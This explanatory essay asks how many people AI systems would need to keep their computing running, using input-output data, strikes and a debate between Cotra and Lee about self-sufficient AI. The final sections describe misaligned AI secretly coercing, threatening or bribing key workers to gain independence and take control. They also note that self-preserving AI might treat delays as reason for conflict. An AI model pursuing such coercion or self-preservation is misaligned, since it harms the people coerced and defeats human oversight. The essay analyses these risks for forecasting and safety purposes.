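Economists can include capital by modeling investment explicitly. Wirkierman's *Structural dynamics in the era of smart technologies* describes how Leontief and Faye Duchin did this in 1986 for the spread of computers and robots through the US economy. In their scenarios, which ran from 1963 to 2000, faster automation let most sectors produce more with fewer workers, but the labor needed to make the new equipment offset some of these savings and slowed the shift of jobs from manufacturing to services.

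Such models usually assume that a machine stays in the sector that bought it. Wirkierman points out that this is a poor assumption for industrial robots, which their owners can reprogram for different jobs. A robot that now packs boxes might later be able to repair a pump. A table that records only its present job would miss the other work it could do, and so could understate AI's independence from human labor.

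Broad industry categories can also hide how much labor a particular product takes. The OECD's *Trade in employment* database covers 45 industries and groups chips with televisions, phones and optical instruments. Suppose half of this industry's sales are chips, which take 2 hours of work per $1,000, and half are televisions, which take 18. The database would show 10 hours per $1,000 for both, five times the true figure for chips. If machines then took over all the work on chips, the average would fall only to 9.

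Prices can distort the results too, because the tables record purchases in money. If a chip maker doubled its prices, the labor embodied in $1,000 worth of chips would halve, even if production stayed the same. Researchers adjust for price changes, but then they have to decide how to compare a chip with a much faster one made five years later.

Data on workers are also missing for many countries. Godé and colleagues had no OECD employment figures for 15 of the countries in their tables, or for the large group combined as "Rest of the World", so they used rougher estimates from another database. Including these estimates raised the share of people behind German production in 2020 who worked abroad from about a quarter to nearly a third. The difference was largest in mining (19 percentage points) and chemicals (18 points), both important to chip making. They also had to count people instead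 of hours because reliable figures for hours were harder to find. Informal work may be missing altogether.

Finally, the figures are old. The employment data that Godé and colleagues used end in 2020, and the latest free version of Eora covers 2017. OECD (2025) has since presented a newer edition of its trade tables, but employment figures from 2020 don't include the people whose labor goes into data centers built since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

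### A table for the AI production chain

Cotra has called for a map of the AI production chain, and an input-output table would be a natural starting point. The table should define its final product in physical terms, such as a given amount of computing power kept running for a year, including replacements for whatever wears out. A separate calculation could add the labor needed to double that computing power, since self-sufficient AI would also have to grow.

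Existing databases contain some of the necessary pieces, but none of those described here has all of them.

| What the table needs | Nearest existing source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow sectors, such as high-purity quartz or lithography machines | Eora, with about 84 sectors per country | Sectors chosen to fit the AI production chain, and recent data |
| Hours of work at each skill level | EXIOBASE, with three skill levels | Specific skills, such as aligning the optics in a lithography machine |
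| Workers' occupations | OECD figures for 43 countries | Detail within broad industries |
| Machines and buildings as inputs | Models like Leontief and Duchin's | Current figures on how fast each kind of equipment wears out |
| Whether machines could replace each group of workers | None of these | Tests or expert estimates |

The occupational figures come from the OECD's *Measuring employment in global value chains by workforce characteristics*, which also divides workers by education, age and gender. Occupation is the most useful of these for judging how much AI depends on human labor. If 10,000 hours of work behind a data center were all unskilled cleaning, robots might soon do it, but ten hours of work by the only team able to repair a certain machine could be much harder to replace.

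As long as any workers are essential, the table should also include the work of keeping them alive. Charasoff and the classical economists treated workers' food and other necessities as inputs to production, just like coal or iron. Suppose each hour of work requires half an hour of other people's work to support the worker. Those people need food and housing too, which takes another quarter of an hour, and so on. The total comes to two hours for each original hour, so the 0.053 hours in a unit of chips would become 0.106. If robots took over the farming and housebuilding, the figure would fall back to 0.053, but the chip factory would depend just as much on its materials workers.

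The last column in the list above, on whether machines could replace each group of workers, is the most important. Its entries can't come from records of who worked where. In the materials sector, for example, someone would have to find out whether a robot could do the essential job, how many such robots existed, and how long they would take to start. The answer could be the same whether the work took 0.053 hours or 0.0053.

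## How many people AI systems could lose, and for how long

Automation shares, wages and working hours describe what people do now. The removal test measures what would happen without those people, as the lashers' strike showed for the port of Rotterdam. For AI as a whole, the result is N(f, T), the smallest number of people AI systems would need to keep a fraction f of their computing capacity running for a time T.

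The definition of N assumes that all but N people disappear without warning and leave behind the machines, spare parts and fuel. The people who remain are the ones most useful to the AI systems, which can train, direct and move them. N includes anyone who has to feed or care for the others, unless machines do that work. Keeping a larger fraction of the chips running, or keeping them running for longer, can raise N but never lower it, because a crew that could keep 90% of the chips running for ten years could also keep half of them running for a month.

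This measure is the closest to Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI, which applies when N is zero for an unlimited time and the AI population can keep growing. If AI became independent overnight, N would drop from at least one to zero, whatever happened to the share of tasks automated. N would also be zero if people still did most of the work but enough robots were ready to replace them.

### Who stays and who leaves

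Suppose the AI production chain employs a million people but could continue with the right 100,000, including at least one of the 20 people who can repair a certain machine. AI systems could then lose 900,000 people if they could choose who stayed, but losing all 20 repairers would eventually stop production.

If a plague killed nine in ten people at random, a team of 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one survivor. But with 100 such teams, all of them essential, the chance that every team had a survivor would be about two in a million.

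The answer to Cotra's question, "how many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs", could therefore be 900,000 or 19 in this example. The first figure shows how much help AI systems would need if they could plan ahead, and the second shows how exposed they are to accidents and strikes.

### A month, ten years and indefinite growth

Most of the AI production chain could stop for a month with little effect on the chips already in use. AI systems would still need electricity, cooling and urgent repairs. A typical data center supports fewer than 200 local jobs, according to a US Chamber of Commerce figure in Fortune (2026), so even 1,000 of them would employ fewer than 200,000 people, not counting those who run the power plants and the grid.

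Over ten years, equipment wears out. Suppose 1% of the working chips fail each month. With no replacements, 99% would still work after a month, 90% after ten months and 30% after ten years. AI systems that could manage on 30% of their capacity would need no chip factories in that time. To stay at 90%, they would have to install almost as many new chips over the decade as they had at the start. Unless those chips had been stockpiled beforehand, the systems would need chip factories, and the mines and equipment makers that supply them.

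Growth requires the most people because f then rises above 100%. If computing capacity had to double every two years, it would reach 32 times its original level after ten. Cotra expects growth over many orders of magnitude to also require new science. For now, growth takes a great deal of construction. Fortune reports that building one data center can employ thousands of people for many months. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes skilled labor as a limit on expansion, alongside chips and power.

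| Time | What has to continue | What could stop |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Power, cooling, urgent repairs | Chip making, mining, construction |
| Ten years | The same, plus replacing worn-out chips and power equipment | Construction of additional data centers |
| Indefinite growth | Everything above, plus construction, mining and research | Only work that serves people |

### Tens of millions today

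In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guessed that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee didn't dispute the figure. Cotra didn't say how long the AI systems would have to be sustained, or at what fraction of their capacity. The figure is far larger than the number of people who work in the data centers, so it presumably covers the whole AI production chain over several years. The number of people needed to sustain the systems for a single month could be much smaller.

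Cotra wants researchers to replace the guess with a detailed account of how many people, machines and power plants an AI population of millions requires, and then to track how the number of people shrinks. Cotra's main concern is whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. AI systems that needed tens of millions of people could hardly take over against the wishes of nearly everyone, but if they needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of defectors or people acting under threat might be enough.

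Lee doubts the number will get that low while people are still needed at all. The remaining work includes jobs in mines and forests, replacing fiber-optic cables on telephone poles, and connecting the fibers in crawl spaces. If AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, and the robots there can do only 99% of the work, someone has to be at that mine to do the rest.

There is good reason to count the people AI systems need as well as the hours of work. Suppose 20,000 sites each need a person for 15 minutes a day. The work adds up to 5,000 hours a day, which 625 people could do in eight-hour shifts if it were all in one place. If the sites are too far apart for anyone to visit two in a day, the work takes 20,000 people.

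But Lee is thinking of everything a modern civilization makes. AI systems trying to survive could drop products that only people use, and a smaller AI population might need one copper mine instead of a hundred. Scattered work therefore means that AI systems need many people only if they have to keep most of today's economy going.

### People with earpieces

Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that AI could rely on unskilled people in this way well before it is fully independent, but thinks it would need tens of millions of them. Lee argues that if a thousand people were enough, AI could already manage with unreliable robots by constantly repairing or replacing them.

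Cotra instead imagined millions of robots doing most of the physical work and a few thousand people doing the rest, as in today's most automated factories. Lee still thought thousands of people would be too few, but didn't know whether millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions would be needed.

The reliability of the robots could matter as much as their skill. If each robot needs one person-day of repair for every week it works, a million robots need about 143,000 people repairing them every day. If each needs only one person-day a year, they need about 2,700. A mechanical improvement that automated no additional tasks could therefore cut the number of people needed for repairs by 98%.

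An earpiece also helps only if the AI knows what to tell the wearer. Lee's thought experiment in which everyone in the chip industry vanishes is a removal test for a single industry. If the rest of humanity really would need decades to restart the factories, how many people AI kept would matter less than whether they included the thousands who know things like which settings keep a particular machine in Taiwan from developing a fault.

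Cotra expects AI to work out by trial and error whatever it has not learned in training, but how well this would work depends on how much time it has. AI systems with a ten-year stock of spare chips could spend several years ruining wafers while learning to make chips, but they might not get a second attempt at making a chemical that a power plant needs if only a month's supply were left.

### The forecasts

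Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and puts the chance that it will exist by early 2036 at more than 50%. Lee puts the chance that it will exist within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI research will change first. Within a couple of years, AI systems would be able to make at least some progress in it without people. A couple of years later, removing the AI systems would slow research more than removing the people would. Within about another year, people would only hinder the research. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data. Making AI production independent of people would then mostly require deploying these systems and building enough robots.

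Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee points to hands that can't match human touch, high energy use, frequent breakdowns and costly repairs.

The number of working robots depends on how long each one lasts as well as how many are made. Cotra believes companies are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they made 10,000 this year and output then doubled every year, they would make about 10 million over ten years. If most of those still worked, AI systems would have the millions of bodies that Cotra thinks they need. But if each robot lasted only a week, fewer than 100,000 would be working at the end of the tenth year. Lee accepts that manufacturing trends are predictable once they begin. Durability is harder to forecast, and poor durability may have slowed the growth of the delivery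 robots Lee has followed.

Lee said he would be persuaded that independence could come fairly soon if the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots rose rapidly, even if the robots had poor hands. Cotra said she would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if machines of any kind stopped taking over more of the AI production chain.

### Ninety-nine percent, then a hundredfold

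Lee expects companies to automate up to 99% of a job and then expand production. Suppose a million people do a job and machines take over 99% of it. The same output now needs 10,000 people. If production then grows a hundredfold, the job needs a million people again.

| Stage | Output | Share of the job automated | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 0% | 1,000,000 |
| After automation | 1 | 99% | 10,000 |
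| After expansion | 100 | 99% | 1,000,000 |

The share automated is 99% in both of the last two rows, and the number of people at work is the same in the first and last rows, so neither figure fully describes what has changed. After the expansion, it takes a million people to maintain all of the output, but 10,000 can maintain a hundredth of it, which is as much as the million used to produce.

Lee's path therefore offers less protection than one might expect from the million jobs. AI systems willing to shrink to 1% of their size could manage with 10,000 people, provided the work could shrink with them. A useful count should give the number of people needed for a fixed amount of computing as well as for a fraction of the current total, because the first number can fall a hundredfold while the second stays the same.

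### Two strikes

Strikes like the one in Rotterdam are partial removal tests. On July 3, 2025, 272 French air traffic controllers, about 26% of the staff, walked out. Avionews reports that 10% of scheduled flights didn't run that day, and at Nice 50% didn't. Eurocontrol, the agency that coordinates European air traffic, recorded more than 300,000 minutes of delay, the most of any day that summer (*Special #FlashBriefing*, 2025). Over the two-day strike, airlines canceled almost 3,000 flights and more than 7,400 ran late, affecting over a million passengers, according to Euronews (2025). Many of them were not going to France, since one in five European flights normally passes over it.

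The second strike affected the AI production chain directly. On June 8, 2026, the union of concrete-truck drivers around Seoul, which has about 7,500 members there, stopped deliveries in a dispute over rates. By the fourth day, concrete supply was below 10% of normal and pouring had stopped at the sites of new SK hynix and Samsung chip plants, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Both SK hynix and Samsung Halted... Crisis Hits Semiconductor Factories*. The strike took effect quickly because builders must pour ready-mixed concrete soon after it is made and can't stockpile it, as Herald Business explains. It ended after a week, and work on the chip plants could resume (TechNews' *混凝土車司機罷工落幕 三星、SK 海力士恢復施工* (2026)).

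The concrete strike shows how much the length of a loss matters. Existing chip factories don't need fresh concrete to run, so AI systems could have gone a month without those drivers and lost no computing capacity. But adding capacity depends on new factories, and four days without the drivers stopped work on two of the largest.

### What strikes cannot show

A strike can understate how much a system depends on people, because it leaves ways of coping that wouldn't exist if everyone disappeared. In South Korea, concrete makers responded to a strike by using their own trucks, leasing others and calling on drivers from a different union. Builders had also brought some work forward because they expected the strike, and SK hynix changed the order of its construction work, according to the Reuters report *South Korea concrete delivery halt threatens Samsung, SK Hynix chip plant work* (Lee and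 Yang, 2026). In France, nearly three-quarters of the controllers stayed at work. In other strikes, managers can fill in.

Courts also limit how many people can leave. When about 400 workers at the drug manufacturer Samsung Biologics began a partial strike in November 2026, a court ruling required key manufacturing to continue at normal levels (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike*). If production there holds up, that will be weak evidence that it can run without people.

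But a strike can also overstate dependence on people. Some of the drivers blocked the entrance to the concrete plant at Samsung's site with their cars, which kept other people from delivering. Companies also have little reason to redesign a process when they expect the strikers back within days. And planes can still take off without controllers, but flights stop because collisions would become too likely. AI systems trying to survive might accept risks that an aviation authority would not.

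In 2026, Samsung and its union disagreed in court about how many workers its chip plants would need during a strike. The 18-day strike, planned for May, could have involved up to 50,000 people, according to New Kerala's *Samsung Wins Court Order Restricting Union Strike in South Korea* (2026). Samsung said it needed at least 7,000 workers on weekdays to keep the plants safe. The union's lawyers argued that weekend staffing would be enough, so the number should be lower. The court ordered the usual staffing for safety equipment and work that protects the silicon wafers, but did not set a number, according to The Financial News' *Although Samsung Electronics Won the Ruling, the Fire Still Smolders* (2026). The chip workers later won a pay deal (TechNews' *不滿三星半導體員工獲優渥獎金，非晶片部門擬抗議* (2026)).

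The company knows its plants best, but it had a reason to ask for a high number, just as the union had a reason to offer a low one. AI companies might similarly prefer a low estimate when selling automation and a high one when regulators ask whether their systems could run without people.

### An experiment nobody can run

Nobody can carry out the removal test in full. A company could send a data center's staff home for a month, but people elsewhere would still be running the grid and making spare parts. Even if each of 100 sites passed such a test while the other 99 had their usual staff, all 100 might fail if everyone left at once.

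AI research is easier to observe than mining or chip making, but even there it is uncertain how many people AI systems could lose, and for how long. Cotra has proposed calling research fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra thinks today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks if people left, but isn't sure. Tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still make some progress over several years. People probably won't notice when agents first become able to continue research alone, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely manage it.

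In practice, N has to be an estimate, with a range that reflects what nobody has tested. That makes it less precise than an automation share. But an automation share of 99% doesn't measure independence, while an estimate of "between one million and 50 million people for ten years" would at least rule it out.

### What AI could improvise

N also depends on what AI systems would invent after people were gone. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive, including self-repair, energy supply and spare-parts management. Several language models rated the difficulty of each on a five-level scale, with people helping on site, helping remotely or not helping. Yamakawa concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century, and that human help could make it much faster.

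Comparing different levels of help makes sense, since AI could do without people on site long before it could do without remote experts. The century figure is much weaker evidence, because it comes from the general knowledge of language models in 2024, and the top level of their scale covered anything that might take over a century.

Cotra also takes seriously a route that would make most of the current AI production chain irrelevant. Highly intelligent AI systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research aimed at building tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. N might then barely change for years, staying in the tens of millions until shortly before it fell to zero, so tracking it would give no warning. Lee thinks very capable AI would probably find a way eventually, but that it could take decades.

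One way to handle this uncertainty is to report two figures. The first would assume that AI systems use only methods that someone has already demonstrated, and the second would also allow for inventions that experts consider plausible within the period. The figures might be close for a month, since there would be little time to invent and build anything, but they could differ by tens of millions of people for indefinite growth.

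### A few willing or coerced people

N can be well above zero and still be low enough for AI to take control. The world has about 8 billion people. If AI systems needed 10 million of them, they would have to win over or coerce one person in 800. If they needed 1,000, they would need one in 8 million. Cotra points out that AI systems could persuade or force people to build what the systems lacked, perhaps in secret, as a misaligned AI does in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*.

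The skills AI needs affect how hard these people would be to find. If it needed 1,000 people to follow instructions through an earpiece, almost any adult would do, and it could replace any who refused. If only 20 people could repair a machine it needed, each would have far more power to refuse, but AI would have to threaten or bribe only one of them.

Yamakawa suggests that humanity might deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep this bargaining power, and warns that AI systems designed to preserve themselves could treat the delay as a reason for conflict. The bargaining power also depends on people acting together. Rotterdam's 700 lashers could stop the port because they all walked out at once and nobody else was ready to do their work.
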